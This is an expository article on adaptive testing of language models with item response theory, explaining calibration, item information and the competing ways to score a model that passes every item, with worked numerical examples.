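# Adaptive testing of AI models stronger than every model used to calibrate the test

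## How an adaptive test scores a language model

In computerized adaptive testing, a program chooses each question based on the answers so far. The next question is harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one, so the test settles around the level at which the examinee answers about half the questions correctly. Nursing and medical licensing boards test people this way. More recently, research groups have applied the method to language models, mainly to save money, because a benchmark can contain thousands of questions, many of them much too easy or much too hard for the model being tested.

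An adaptive test works only if the difficulty of each question is known beforehand. For language models, researchers usually estimate difficulty from the answers of earlier models. When a new model is stronger than all of them, it can answer the hardest questions correctly. The test then has no harder questions to give, and it is unclear how well the score measures the model's ability.

An *item* is one question or task, which a model passes or fails. The *item bank* is the set of items the program draws from. *Calibration* estimates the items' difficulty, and any other item parameters, from the answers of a set of models called the *calibration models*.

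### The chance of passing an item

The statistics come from item response theory, which psychometricians developed for testing people. It puts models and items on a single line. A model's position on the line is its ability, θ, and an item's position is its difficulty, b. In the simplest version, which bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, the chance of a pass depends only on the distance between the two:

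P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time, and a model one unit above it passes 73% of the time. The unit is called a *logit*. Ability minus difficulty, θ − b, equals the logarithm of the odds of passing, so each extra logit multiplies those odds by about 2.7. The probability of passing approaches 1 but never reaches it, so even a very strong model has a small chance of failing an easy item.

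Rasch's formula assumes that the chance of a pass rises equally steeply for every item. Real items differ in this, so the two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, which sets the steepness:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With a discrimination of a = 2, a model one logit above the item's difficulty passes 88% of the time, instead of 73% with a = 1. The curves of two items with different discriminations cross, as Partchev (2004) points out in *A visual guide to item response theory*, so one item can be harder than the other for weak examinees but easier for strong ones.

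Multiple-choice questions bring in another complication, since a model that knows nothing will still hit the right option now and then. The three-parameter model therefore adds a floor, c:

P(pass) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

For a question with four options, c is about 0.25, so a model with θ = b answers correctly 62.5% of the time. Partchev has some reservations about c because it treats guessing as a property of the question, even though the examinee does the guessing.

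Once the item parameters are known, the program looks for the ability, θ, that best accounts for a model's record. It multiplies together the probabilities of all the observed passes and failures, assuming that the answers are independent of one another once ability is given, and finds the θ that makes the product largest. This method fails if the model has passed every item. Under the Rasch model, the score on a given set of items depends only on the number of passes. The two-parameter model weights each pass by the item's discrimination, so two language models with the same accuracy can get different scores. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) report two models that each answered 83.3% of the items correctly on WinoGrande, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The higher-scoring model had done better on the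 harder items, which in that bank also discriminated more.

### How calibration fixes the scale

Calibration starts from a table with one row per model, one column per item, and a pass or a failure in each cell. The software has to estimate both the models' abilities and the items' difficulties from this table. If the abilities were known, it could find an item's difficulty by plotting the share of models that passed at each ability level and shifting the logistic curve along the ability scale until it matched. Known difficulties would make the abilities just as easy to estimate. Since neither is known, one common procedure takes the raw scores as rough abilities, fits the items to them, uses those items to improve the abilities, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

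The procedure estimates an item's curve only from the answers of the models in the table. Partchev simulates 1,000 examinees with normally distributed abilities (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and gives them an item of difficulty b = 2.4. Hardly any of them are likely to pass, so the data show only the lower left part of the curve. The fit still succeeds in this simulation because the answers follow the logistic formula by construction, and the logistic curve has a fixed shape, so part of it is enough to locate the whole.

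The zero of the scale is a convention. The formulas contain only the difference θ − b, so adding 3.14 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. In the two- and three-parameter models the unit is a convention too: one can stretch all abilities and difficulties by some factor and divide the discriminations by it. Software removes the freedom by decree, typically by giving the calibration sample a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. (In the Rasch model the formula itself fixes the unit, and only the zero is open.)

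An item's difficulty, b, depends on which models were used to calibrate it. An item with b = 2 is two units above the average calibration model. Recalibrating the same item on models that are one unit stronger on average, with the same spread, gives b = 1. Likewise, an ability of 6 can be interpreted only by knowing which models define the zero.

### What one more item is worth

Some items narrow down a model's ability more than others, and psychometricians measure each item's contribution as *information*. For a Rasch item, information is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of passing. This is also the variance of a pass-or-fail result. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5, where the outcome is most uncertain and the model's ability θ equals the item's difficulty b. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square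 root of the total.

| Ability minus difficulty (logits) | Chance of a pass | Information from one Rasch item | Items needed for a total of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 4 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 6 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 10 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 23 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 57 |

A total information of 1 gives a standard error of one logit, which is coarse. Reducing the error to 0.3 logits takes 45 items if their difficulty matches the model's ability, and about 630 if they are all four logits easier.

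The information collapses because we learn little about a model's ability from a result we could have predicted. A model four logits above an item passes it 98.2% of the time, and a model five logits above passes it 99.3% of the time, so over a hundred such items the two would differ by about one failure. Beyond the range of the table, each further logit cuts the information to a little over a third of what it was.

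More discriminating items provide even less information about a model far above their difficulty, because they concentrate their information in a narrow band around it. In the two-parameter model, an item's information is a²p(1 − p), which peaks at a²/4. An item with a = 2 therefore yields 1.0 at its own difficulty, four times the Rasch value, but only 0.0013 four logits higher, less than a tenth of what the Rasch item yields there. A guessing floor also reduces information. With c = 0.25 and a = 1, an item at the model's own level yields 0.15, compared with 0.25 for the Rasch item.

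### The adaptive loop

The program keeps an estimate of the model's ability. At each step, it computes how much information each unused item would give at that estimate, administers the most informative item, scores the answer, and revises the estimate. It repeats these steps until a stopping rule ends the test.

Suppose a bank of Rasch items has one at every difficulty, the test starts at θ = 0, and the estimate uses a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without a prior like this, a single pass would send the estimate to infinity. The first item has b = 0 and the model passes, which raises the estimate to 0.40. The next item has b = 0.40, the model passes again, and the estimate rises to 0.74. At b = 0.74 the model fails, and the estimate drops to 0.45. The steps get smaller as the model answers more items. If the bank has items near the model's level, the test selects those,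 and each gives close to the maximum information of 0.25.

The test stops either after a fixed number of items or once the standard error falls to a target. With a target, the length of the test depends on the model. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used a target to test successive training snapshots of OLMo1-7B, an open model. The test took around 20 items at the start of training and over 80 midway.

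### Three tests and the examinees behind them

Fluid Benchmarking, the method of Hofmann and colleagues, tracks models through pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from text. It uses the two-parameter model, fitted separately to each of six benchmarks. Hofmann and colleagues calibrated it on only 102 pretrained models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results for open models. They left out fine-tuned and merged models because clusters of near-identical models could distort the fit. To judge the scores, they checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that targets the same skill. With 50 items per benchmark, the prediction was off by 8.8 ranks on average, compared with 15.2 when they used plain accuracy on 50 randomly drawn items.

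ATLAS, Li and colleagues' system, tests finished models and uses the three-parameter model. Its calibration sets also come from the Open LLM Leaderboard but are far larger, ranging from 3,467 models for HellaSwag (a benchmark in which the model picks the right continuation of a passage) to 4,680 for WinoGrande. The test starts at θ = 0 and draws each item after the first at random from the five most informative, so that it doesn't give every model the same few items. It stops when the standard error reaches a threshold of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. On HellaSwag, the strictest threshold required an average of 41 items from a bank of 5,600, and the ability estimates differed from the full-bank estimates by 0.157 on average. The tested models were a tenth of the same leaderboard population, selected to have a similar spread of ability to the calibration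 models, so this result is little evidence of how accurately ATLAS would score a model stronger than all of them.

Fluid Benchmarking keeps items that no calibration model passed. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that these items all get effectively the same top difficulty, because the data provide no way to rank them. ATLAS removes such items because it drops every item whose results hardly vary across models. The hardest items left in its bank are ones that at least one calibration model passed.

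The third test was calibrated on students rather than models. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 2,815 multiple-choice questions from a confidential Chinese examination for medical undergraduates. The questions' two-parameter values were estimated from the answers of more than 40,000 students in their fourth or fifth year, and zero on this scale is about the average student's ability. The researchers gave 38 language models both the full bank and an adaptive version that stopped at a standard error of 0.316. The adaptive version needed 37 items on average, and its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank.

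The test needed many more items than that average for o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. o1 scored 2.25 on the full bank, where the hardest question has a difficulty of 1.44. It took 73 items to reach the required precision, compared with 23 for each of three models not far above the average student, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. A standard error of 0.316 corresponds to a total information of 10, so each item contributed roughly 0.4 for the models near zero and little more than 0.1 for o1. The test could still reach the required precision for o1 because o1 was less than one logit above the hardest question and failed seven of its 73 items.

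### Ten items and a model far above them

In a simple made-up example, the hardest items in a bank are ten Rasch items, all with difficulty b = 2, on a scale where the calibration models' abilities have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average calibration model has a 12% chance of passing each item, and if abilities are normally distributed, only about one calibration model in 44 can be expected to pass at least half of them. A new model has a true ability of 6, which the tester must estimate from these ten items alone.

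Ten items of exactly equal difficulty resemble the hardest items in a Fluid Benchmarking bank. Hofmann and colleagues expect that a model better than every calibration model would quickly reach the items that share the highest difficulty, and that the test could not distinguish any more finely among those items.

The new model is four logits above each item, so it has a 98.2% chance of passing each one and an 83% chance of passing all ten. At its ability level, the ten items together give an information of 0.18, which would correspond to a standard error of about 2.4 logits. For a model at θ = 2, the same items give an information of 2.5 and a standard error of 0.63. A model at θ = 5 would pass all ten items 62% of the time, and a model at θ = 7 would pass them all 94% of the time, so ten passes is the most probable result for both of these models as well as for the new one.

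## What counts as being stronger than the calibration models

The made-up model with an ability of 6 outruns both the calibration models and the hardest items, and it will probably pass everything it is given. With a real model, one of these can be true while the others are false, so it helps to keep four conditions apart:

- A model is *above the calibration models* if its ability exceeds that of the ablest one.
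- A model is *above the bank* if its ability exceeds the difficulty of the hardest item whose difficulty is well estimated.
- A model has an *all-correct record* if it passed every item in its test.
- A test is *saturated* for a group of models if it no longer separates the strongest of them because they all score near its ceiling.

An all-correct record is an observable fact about one set of answers. Whether a model is above the calibration models or above the bank depends on its true ability, which nobody observes. Saturation concerns several models together.

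### Above the calibration models, but not above the bank

An item bank can contain items whose difficulty exceeds the ability of the strongest calibration model. Suppose 100 calibration models have normally distributed abilities with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The strongest will have an ability of about 2.5. A Rasch item with b = 3 is half a logit above that, yet about seven of the 100 models should pass it, because even models well below an item's difficulty pass it occasionally. Seven passes and 93 failures are enough to estimate the item's difficulty with a standard error of about 0.4 logits. A new model at θ = 2.8 would be stronger than every calibration model and still fail this item more often than not.

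In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) calibrated Rasch items on nine open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, each of which attempted every item 40 times. Their test covers four categories of behaviour, each with its own scale. One category consists of harmful requests, often disguised, which a model passes by refusing. On this scale, the ablest calibration model is at 1.05, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which was not used for calibration, is at 1.78. They then used a search program to compose new items that Phi-4-reasoning-plus passed about half the time. The nine calibration models' results on these items varied enough to calibrate 48 of the 51. Phi-4-reasoning-plus was therefore above all nine models but had calibrated items near its own level, many of which it failed.

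"Stronger" also has to refer to a particular scale. Each of the four categories has a different strongest model among the nine. Falcon-H1R-7B, which has only 7 billion parameters, is stronger than all nine in three categories and weaker than all nine in the fourth, which measures how well a model avoids refusing harmless requests.

### Above the bank, but not above the calibration examinees

o1 scored 2.25 on Zheng and colleagues' medical examination, above the hardest question's difficulty of 1.44 but probably not above all the students whose answers calibrated the test. If the students' abilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, nearly 500 of the 40,000 would be above 2.25. The examination has no questions hard enough to match those students' ability either, presumably because it is meant to separate candidates around a pass mark.

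The o1 model did not answer every item correctly either. A model at 2.25 still has about a 31% chance of failing a Rasch item at 1.44, so we should expect some failures even from a model whose ability is above the difficulty of every item. Chance failures become rare only when ability is much further above difficulty. Even the made-up model with θ = 6 has a 17% chance of failing at least one of its ten items.

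### An all-correct record from a model inside the range

Suppose the strongest calibration model is at θ = 3 and the hardest well-estimated item is at b = 2.5. A model at θ = 2 is below both. If the test gives it five items with b = 2, it has a 1/2 chance of passing each one and a 1/32 chance, or about 3%, of passing all five. An evaluator who tests 100 such models should expect about three of them to pass all five.

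All-correct records are much more common early in an adaptive test, because the test starts with items of average difficulty. In the run described earlier, the first three items had difficulties of 0, 0.40 and 0.74. A model at θ = 2 passes all three 57% of the time. So the evaluator has to consider how many items the model passed and how difficult they were. A model at θ = 2 has about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten items in a row with b = 2, and about a one in a million chance of passing twenty.

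Each of these cases meets only one of the three conditions, so none of the conditions implies another. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is above the calibration models, o1 is above the bank (if the assumption about the students is right), and the lucky model at θ = 2 has the all-correct record.

### Items that every calibration model failed

The definition of being above the bank specifies well-estimated difficulties because a bank may also contain items that no calibration model passed, and their difficulties are not well estimated. These items may seem to extend the test upward, since a new model could pass some and fail others, and the program lists a difficulty for each.

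The calibration data put no upper limit on that difficulty. If an item has b = 4, there is only about a 6% chance that all 100 calibration models fail it, so a difficulty that low is unlikely. At b = 6 the chance is about 67%, and at b = 10 it is above 99%. The likelihood keeps rising as b grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. We can tell from the 100 failures that the item is hard, but not whether it is two logits harder than the hardest calibrated item or seven.

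Any finite difficulty for such an item must therefore come from something other than the data. Some fitting programs stop at a fixed bound, so with the same data, a bound of 6 would give b = 6 and a bound of 10 would give b = 10. Hofmann and colleagues put priors on the item parameters, which keeps the difficulty finite. Changing the bound or the prior changes the item's estimated difficulty and the estimated ability of any new model that passes it.

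Wang and colleagues found that, for usable sets of items, the standard error of the worst-estimated difficulty was between about 0.15 and 1 logit. When they included items on which every calibration model's pass rate was 0% or 100%, it rose to about a million logits, which is effectively infinite. To exclude these items, they keep an item only if at least one of the nine models passed it on between 20% and 80% of its attempts.

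The items that every calibration model failed are still worth keeping. A new model that passes some of them has done something no calibration model did, provided the items are scored correctly. But until someone calibrates these items with models that sometimes pass them, they cannot show how far the new model's ability exceeds the difficulty of the other items.

### Saturation concerns a group

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark allows in practice. They treat the scores as indistinguishable if the gap between the best and fifth-best models is less than about twice its standard error. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, they call this *stagnation*, which a new kind of model may end. They acknowledge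 that saturation and stagnation are often hard to tell apart, since evaluators rarely know where the ceiling is. In their own calculations they use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so a tight cluster of scores at 60% can look much like one at 98%.

A test can saturate without any model having an all-correct record. If 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, for example, five excellent models may all score around 95%. One all-correct record doesn't by itself mean a test is saturated, because the next four models may be far behind and well separated. A test can also saturate without any model stronger than the calibration models. If the bank is easy enough, the best calibration models will already be tied at the top.

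A group of models can also saturate individual items. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts an item as saturated when all three models being compared answer it correctly. If three models each had 90% accuracy and their errors were independent, about 73% of the items would be saturated, even though no model was close to a perfect score. The remaining 27% would still help show which model is better.

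Scores on the ten items with b = 2 saturate quickly above the bank's difficulty range. Models at θ = 5, 6 and 7 would all pass all ten in nearly half of comparisons, leaving them with identical records.

### The coverage assumption

Adaptive tests rest on the assumption that the calibration models span the abilities of the models to be tested. Wang and colleagues state this assumption and say that nothing guarantees it will hold for future models.

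Coverage matters because the calibration models largely determine which items enter the bank with a usable difficulty. Under the Rasch formula, a model passes 20% of its attempts at an item about 1.4 logits above its ability. With Wang and colleagues' rule for keeping items, the hardest item can therefore be at most about 1.4 logits above the most able calibration model, apart from sampling noise and departures from the formula. On the scale for refusing harmful requests, that puts the top of the original bank at about 2.4, whereas Falcon-H1R-7B scored 3.60.

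A nursing board can usually count on its calibration data to cover new candidates' range of ability, because each year's candidates resemble the previous year's. Language models, however, improve from one release to the next, and the calibration data are always older than the model being tested. New frontier models are the most likely to fall outside the calibrated range, because developers build them to outperform earlier models. The calibration models also tend to come from public leaderboards of open models, which may not include the strongest models available at the time.

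Adding more old models to the calibration set does little about this. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests a related method, which predicts a model's scores on whole benchmarks from a table of other models' scores. For each of 27 newly released models, the method could use only the scores of earlier models, plus one, five or ten of the new model's own scores. Those few scores improved the predictions more than adding older models did.

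There is some evidence of what it costs to break the assumption. In Wang and colleagues' tests of five models that had taken no part in the calibration, the adaptive estimate differed from the full-bank estimate by 0.13 to 0.24 logits on average when the model was inside the calibration range. Outside it, the average difference was between 0.38 and 0.74 logits in three of the categories. (In the remaining category it was only 0.09, but that figure comes from a single model just outside the range.)

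Li and colleagues report a milder result for ATLAS. They calibrated it on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested it on 322 later ones, using ARC, a benchmark of science questions. At the strictest stopping threshold, the average error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. This offers only limited reassurance, because a later release date doesn't make a model stronger than all earlier ones, and many of the 322 were probably well within the ability range of the calibration models. The error is also measured against the ability estimate from the full question bank, which has the same ceiling as the adaptive test.

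### What an evaluator can observe

An all-correct record is the only one of the four conditions that an evaluator can see directly from a single test. The record is more useful when reported with the number of items and their difficulties, because passing three average items and passing twenty of the hardest both count as all-correct.

An evaluator can judge whether a model is stronger than the calibration models by comparing its estimated ability with theirs. Hofmann and colleagues point out that nothing in the method caps a new model's estimate at the level of the strongest calibration model. But this comparison can be wrong, especially after a short test. Wang and colleagues' five models and four categories give 20 comparisons. In three of them, the adaptive estimate falls on the wrong side of the edge of the calibration models' range, assuming the full-bank estimate is correct. The largest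 error was for Phi-4-reasoning-plus on a scale that measures resistance to users who press a model to accept a false answer. The strongest calibration model is at 2.18. The adaptive test put Phi-4-reasoning-plus at 1.78, inside the range, while the full bank put it at 3.13.

A model's results on the hardest well-calibrated items show whether its ability is above the range of the item bank. On ten items of difficulty b = 2, a model of ability θ = 2 has only a 1.1% chance of passing nine or more, so nine passes are good evidence of an ability above 2. This test depends on accurate difficulty estimates and should leave out items that every calibration model failed.

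To detect saturation, an evaluator needs the scores of several strong models, not just one, along with their standard errors and a rough idea of the highest achievable score.

If a model passes all of the hardest items, the evaluator can't tell how far above them its ability is. More passes let the evaluator reject low abilities with more confidence, but they set no upper limit. If the strongest calibration model is also above the hardest items, comparing the two models is unreliable too, because the same items have to measure both.

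## The unbounded estimate from an all-correct record

Maximum likelihood estimation selects the ability that makes the observed answers most probable. When a model passes every item, no finite ability does this, so a tester who wants a finite estimate needs another method.

### Why the likelihood has no maximum

Suppose a model has passed n Rasch items with difficulties b₁ to bₙ. The likelihood of this record is the product of the n chances of a pass:

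L(θ) = σ(θ − b₁) × σ(θ − b₂) × … × σ(θ − bₙ)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the logistic function in Rasch's formula. Every factor is positive and increases with θ, so the product, which is the likelihood of the record, also increases with θ. It approaches 1 but never reaches it, so it has no maximum. Testers usually call the maximum-likelihood estimate infinite in this case.

For the ten items with b = 2, the likelihood of an all-correct record is 0.001 at θ = 2, 0.28 at θ = 4, 0.83 at θ = 6 and 0.997 at θ = 10. The curve is nearly flat beyond θ = 6, so a model at θ = 10 is only 1.2 times as likely to produce the record as a model at θ = 6. With one failure, the estimate would be finite, because the likelihood of nine passes out of ten peaks at θ = 2 + ln 9 = 4.20.

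Discrimination doesn't change the result. Under the two-parameter model each factor becomes σ(a(θ − b)), which still increases with θ as long as a is positive. Briggs, in *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT*, works through a case with two items, one with a = 1 and b = 0 and the other with a = 2 and b = 2, and finds no maximum when the examinee passes both. He also fits the two-parameter model to the answers of 1,500 students on 31 mathematics questions from a Colorado state test. Two of the students had perfect scores, and the software returned "Inf" as their ability. (An item that weaker models pass more often than stronger ones has a negative a and can produce a finite maximum, but such an item is usually faulty.)

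A guessing floor c affects only the low end of the curve. Each factor in the likelihood becomes c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)), which still rises toward 1 as θ increases. As θ falls, the likelihood of n correct answers approaches cⁿ instead of zero. For ten questions with four options each, this limit is about one in a million.

If the software estimates abilities and difficulties together during calibration, neither a model that passed every item nor an item that every model failed has a finite maximum-likelihood estimate. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Response Analysis* (2017) avoids this by setting a limit in advance on the size of all the parameters.

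### A lower bound with no upper bound

An all-correct record does rule out low abilities. To find out which ones, we can look for the ability at which a perfect record on the ten items has a probability of only 5%:

σ(θ − 2)¹⁰ = 0.05

Taking the tenth root gives σ(θ − 2) = 0.741, so θ = 2 + ln(0.741/0.259) = 3.05. A model with ability below 3.05 would pass all ten items less than 5% of the time, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the new model's ability is above 3.05. If the model passes forty such items, this lower bound rises to 4.55. On a long test of n items, the bound is roughly ln(n/3) above the items' difficulty, so doubling the number of items raises it by about 0.7 logits.

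The 95% refers to the procedure, which over many tests puts the bound above the model's true ability at most 5% of the time. The bound therefore usually stays well below the true ability. To raise the bound to 6, a model would have to pass 166 consecutive items with b = 2, and a model whose ability is exactly 6 has just under a 5% chance of doing so.

We can't construct an upper bound in the same way. That would require abilities high enough to make the all-correct record improbable, but higher abilities only make it more probable.

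Steeper items give a lower bound closer to their own difficulty, because a model whose ability is only slightly above that difficulty passes them nearly every time. The bound is 2.53 if the ten items have a = 2 and 4.10 if they have a = 0.5. Adding a guessing floor of 0.25 to the original Rasch items lowers the bound from 3.05 to 2.64, since some of the passes may have been luck.

All of these figures treat the item difficulties as known. Zhang and Lu (2007), in *Refinement of a Bias-Correction Procedure for the Weighted Likelihood Estimator of Ability*, warn that conclusions about ability can be misleading when testers treat estimated item parameters as exact. If calibration placed all ten items half a logit too high, the lower bound is also half a logit too high.

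### Fixed top scores and adjusted scores

An infinite score is awkward to report and can't be averaged, so testers commonly replace it. One option is a fixed top score. Han (2016) notes in *Maximum Likelihood Score Estimation Method With Fences for Short-Length Tests* that testers often set an upper limit on ability and cut off estimates there. With a limit of 6, every model with an all-correct record scores 6, whether it passed three average items or forty of the hardest ones.

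Other testers treat a perfect score as slightly less than perfect. Winsteps, a program for Rasch analysis, subtracts 0.3 points by default and finds the ability at which the expected number of passes equals the reduced score. Ten passes out of ten count as 9.7, so the ability estimate from the ten items with b = 2 is 2 + ln(9.7/0.3) = 5.48.

The size of the subtraction is a convention. The program's help page, Winsteps' *EXTRSCORE= extreme score adjustment for extreme measures = 0.3*, says that there is no correct value and gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the reasonable range. It says that the statistician Joseph Berkson recommended 0.5 and that work by John Tukey suggests 0.167. For the ten items, subtracting 0.5 gives an ability of 4.94 and subtracting 0.1 gives 6.60, so this setting can change the new model's estimate by more than one and a half logits.

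Wright (1998), in *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores*, justifies such adjustments by assuming that examinees are only given tests that seem relevant to them. A perfect score then probably means an ability only slightly above the test's range. His rule of thumb is to place the estimate for a perfect score at least one logit above the estimate for a single failure, and to require convincing justification for a gap of more than 1.2 logits. On the ten items, that would put the estimate for a perfect score between 5.20 and 5.40.

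Wright's assumption is reasonable for a school class taking a test written for its grade, but much harder to defend for a new model tested with a bank calibrated on older, weaker ones. The tester wants to find out whether the new model is slightly or far above the bank, and the assumption fixes the answer before the test is given.

Wright lists several other methods that use no population distribution. One picks the ability at which a perfect record has a 50% chance, which is 4.63 for the ten items. Another picks the lowest ability that differs significantly from the score for nine passes, which is 5.94. He considers most differences between his methods hair-splitting, but these two differ by 1.3 logits on the ten items.

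### Imaginary items as fences

Wright also describes adding two artificial answers to each record, one pass and one failure, so that no record can be all-correct or all-wrong. Han's *fences* use the same idea, but place the two imaginary items at the edges of the ability range, with a pass on a very easy item and a failure on a very hard one. *Analyzing the Maximum Likelihood Score Estimation Method with Fences in ca-MST* (Şahin and Boztunç Öztürk, 2019) gives typical difficulties of −3.5 and 3.5, with a discrimination of 3 for both.

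The imaginary failure becomes less probable as θ rises, which gives the likelihood a maximum. Passing all ten items with b = 2 gives an estimate of 3.59, and passing forty such items gives 4.56. Enough real passes can therefore push the estimate more than a logit beyond the fence.

Han presents fences as a way to avoid the shrinkage of Bayesian estimates. This is plausible for examinees well inside the fences, where the two imaginary answers are almost certain anyway and barely change the estimate. But near the upper fence, the imaginary failure lowers the estimate much as a real one would. For nine passes out of ten, fences at ±3.5 lower the estimate from 4.20 to 3.32.

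Moving the fences outward reduces this effect, but the tester has to decide how far. Quantargo's *mlef methods*, a manual page for the TestDesign software, lists default fence difficulties of −5 and 5 and a discrimination of 5. With these values, the all-correct record on ten items scores 4.63, a full logit higher than with Han's values. The upper fence belongs where the tester expects the range of ability to end, but the tester has little basis for that expectation when the new model is stronger than every earlier one.

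### Warm's weighted likelihood

On a test of limited length, maximum likelihood tends to give estimates that are too extreme, and the worst case is an infinite estimate for a perfect score. Warm (1985) derived a correction for this bias in *Weighted Likelihood Estimation of ability in item response theory*, and the correction also keeps the estimate finite.

The derivation starts from the slope of the log-likelihood, S(θ). Maximum likelihood looks for the ability at which this slope is zero. For Rasch items, S(θ) is the number of passes minus the expected number of passes, and its own slope is −I, where I is the total information at θ. Let e be the error of the estimate, and let I′ be the rate at which information changes with ability. Expanding S around the true ability gives

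0 ≈ S(θ) − eI − ½e²I′

Over many repetitions of the test, S(θ) averages zero and e² averages about 1/I. This leaves

average error ≈ −I′ / (2I²)

When a model's ability is above the difficulty of the items, information falls as ability rises. I′ is then negative and the average error is positive, so maximum likelihood overestimates the model's ability. *Hot on the trail of Warm* (2020), a post on the blog of the psychometrics program dexter, credits this formula to the psychometrician Frederic Lord, who suggested subtracting the bias from the estimate afterwards. This doesn't help with an all-correct record, because subtracting a correction from an infinite estimate doesn't give a usable number.

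Warm instead changed the equation that the estimate has to solve. He added a term w′ to the slope, so the condition becomes S(θ) + w′(θ) = 0. Repeating the expansion gives an average error of about (w′ − I′/(2I)) / I, which is zero when w′ = I′/(2I). The function with that slope is w = ½ ln I. Adding ½ ln I to the log-likelihood is the same as multiplying the likelihood by √I, so the weighted likelihood estimate is the θ that maximizes

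L(θ) × √I(θ)

For an all-correct record, L(θ) levels off toward 1 while √I(θ) falls toward zero, and their product has a peak. If all n items are Rasch items of difficulty b and p is the chance of passing one, then L = pⁿ and I = np(1 − p). Apart from a constant, the product is pⁿ⁺½(1 − p)½, which is largest at p = (n + ½)/(n + 1). The odds of a pass are then 2n + 1, and the estimate is

θ = b + ln(2n + 1)

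This gives an estimate of 5.04 for ten items with b = 2 and 6.39 for forty such items. Adding half a pass and half a failure to the record gives the same answer. According to dexter, J. B. S. Haldane proposed this correction in 1956.

The weight √I works mathematically like a prior, and statisticians call it the Jeffreys prior. But it depends only on the items and doesn't describe a population of examinees. Warm doubted that it made sense to call it a prior, because his method uses the same weight for two groups even if one is known to be much more able.

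For years it was unclear whether the weighted estimate was always finite. Magis and Verhelst proved that it is, whatever the number of items, their parameters and the answers, in *On the Finiteness of the Weighted Likelihood Estimator of Ability* (2016). Their proof covers the one-, two- and three-parameter models, the four-parameter model (which also caps the chance of a pass below 1) and the main models for items with partial credit. In a talk, *On the finiteness and uniqueness of the weighted likelihood estimator*, they added that with partial credit the equation can have more than one solution.

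A finite estimate can still be far off. If a model at θ = 6 took the ten-item test many times, its weighted estimates would average 4.84, more than a logit too low, and none could exceed 5.04. Warm's correction removes the main part of the bias when a test provides plenty of information, but the information from these ten items is only 0.18 at θ = 6.

### The same record under each repair

| Treatment of an all-correct record, Rasch items with b = 2 | Ten items | Forty items |
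|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | infinite | infinite |
| Fixed top score of 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Perfect score lowered by 0.5 points | 4.94 | 6.37 |
| Perfect score lowered by 0.3 points | 5.48 | 6.89 |
| Perfect score lowered by 0.1 points | 6.60 | 7.99 |
| Fences at ±3.5, a = 3 | 3.59 | 4.56 |
| Fences at ±5, a = 5 | 4.63 | 4.93 |
| Warm's weighted likelihood | 5.04 | 6.39 |
| *95% lower bound, for comparison* | 3.05 | 4.55 |

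The model is the same in every row. For ten items, the finite scores range from 3.59 to 6.60 only because the methods differ.

All of the finite scores except the fixed top score also depend on the length of the test. Quadrupling the number of items adds about 1.4 logits under the score adjustments and Warm's method. Under Warm's method, two models with abilities of 5 and 7 that pass the same ten items both get 5.04, but a model that passes forty gets 6.39 even if it is no stronger than either. A model that fails one of the forty items still gets 5.27, more than a model that passes ten out of ten.

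The difficulty of the items also matters. An example on the Winsteps help page has two perfect scores, one on six easier items and the other on 21 harder ones. The first gets an estimate of 5.11 and the second 5.83.

Standard errors don't make up for this. At Warm's estimate, the standard error is 1.52 logits for ten items and 1.44 for forty. For an all-correct record on Rasch items, it stays above √2 (about 1.41) however many items the model passes. This is because the expected number of failures at Warm's estimate is always less than one half, and the total information is smaller still, since p(1 − p) is less than 1 − p for each item. As the model passes more items, the estimate moves further away from them, which cancels nearly all of the precision the extra items would have added.

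### What the simulations compare

*Handling Extreme Scores in Vertically Scaled Fixed-Length Computerized Adaptive Tests* (2022) compares several ways to replace the unbounded estimate in American school tests that use the Rasch model and put all grades on one scale. It uses simulated examinees and data from a working adaptive test. A good score for an all-correct record had to be finite, higher than the maximum-likelihood score of students with one wrong answer, and higher than the difficulty of the items those students saw. The methods based on maximum likelihood met these conditions, as did fixed constants and Bayesian estimates whose prior had a standard deviation of at least 4.

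On the ten-item test, one failure gives a maximum-likelihood score of 4.20, so a perfect record has to score higher than that. Warm's estimate of 5.04 does, but the 3.59 from fences at ±3.5 does not. A fixed constant works only if the tester sets it above 4.20. On forty items, one failure gives 5.66, and even fences at ±5 give a perfect record a lower score than that.

These conditions ensure that a perfect record doesn't rank below an imperfect one on the same items, which is a sensible requirement for a school report. They don't determine whether a perfect scorer's true ability is one logit above the items or four.

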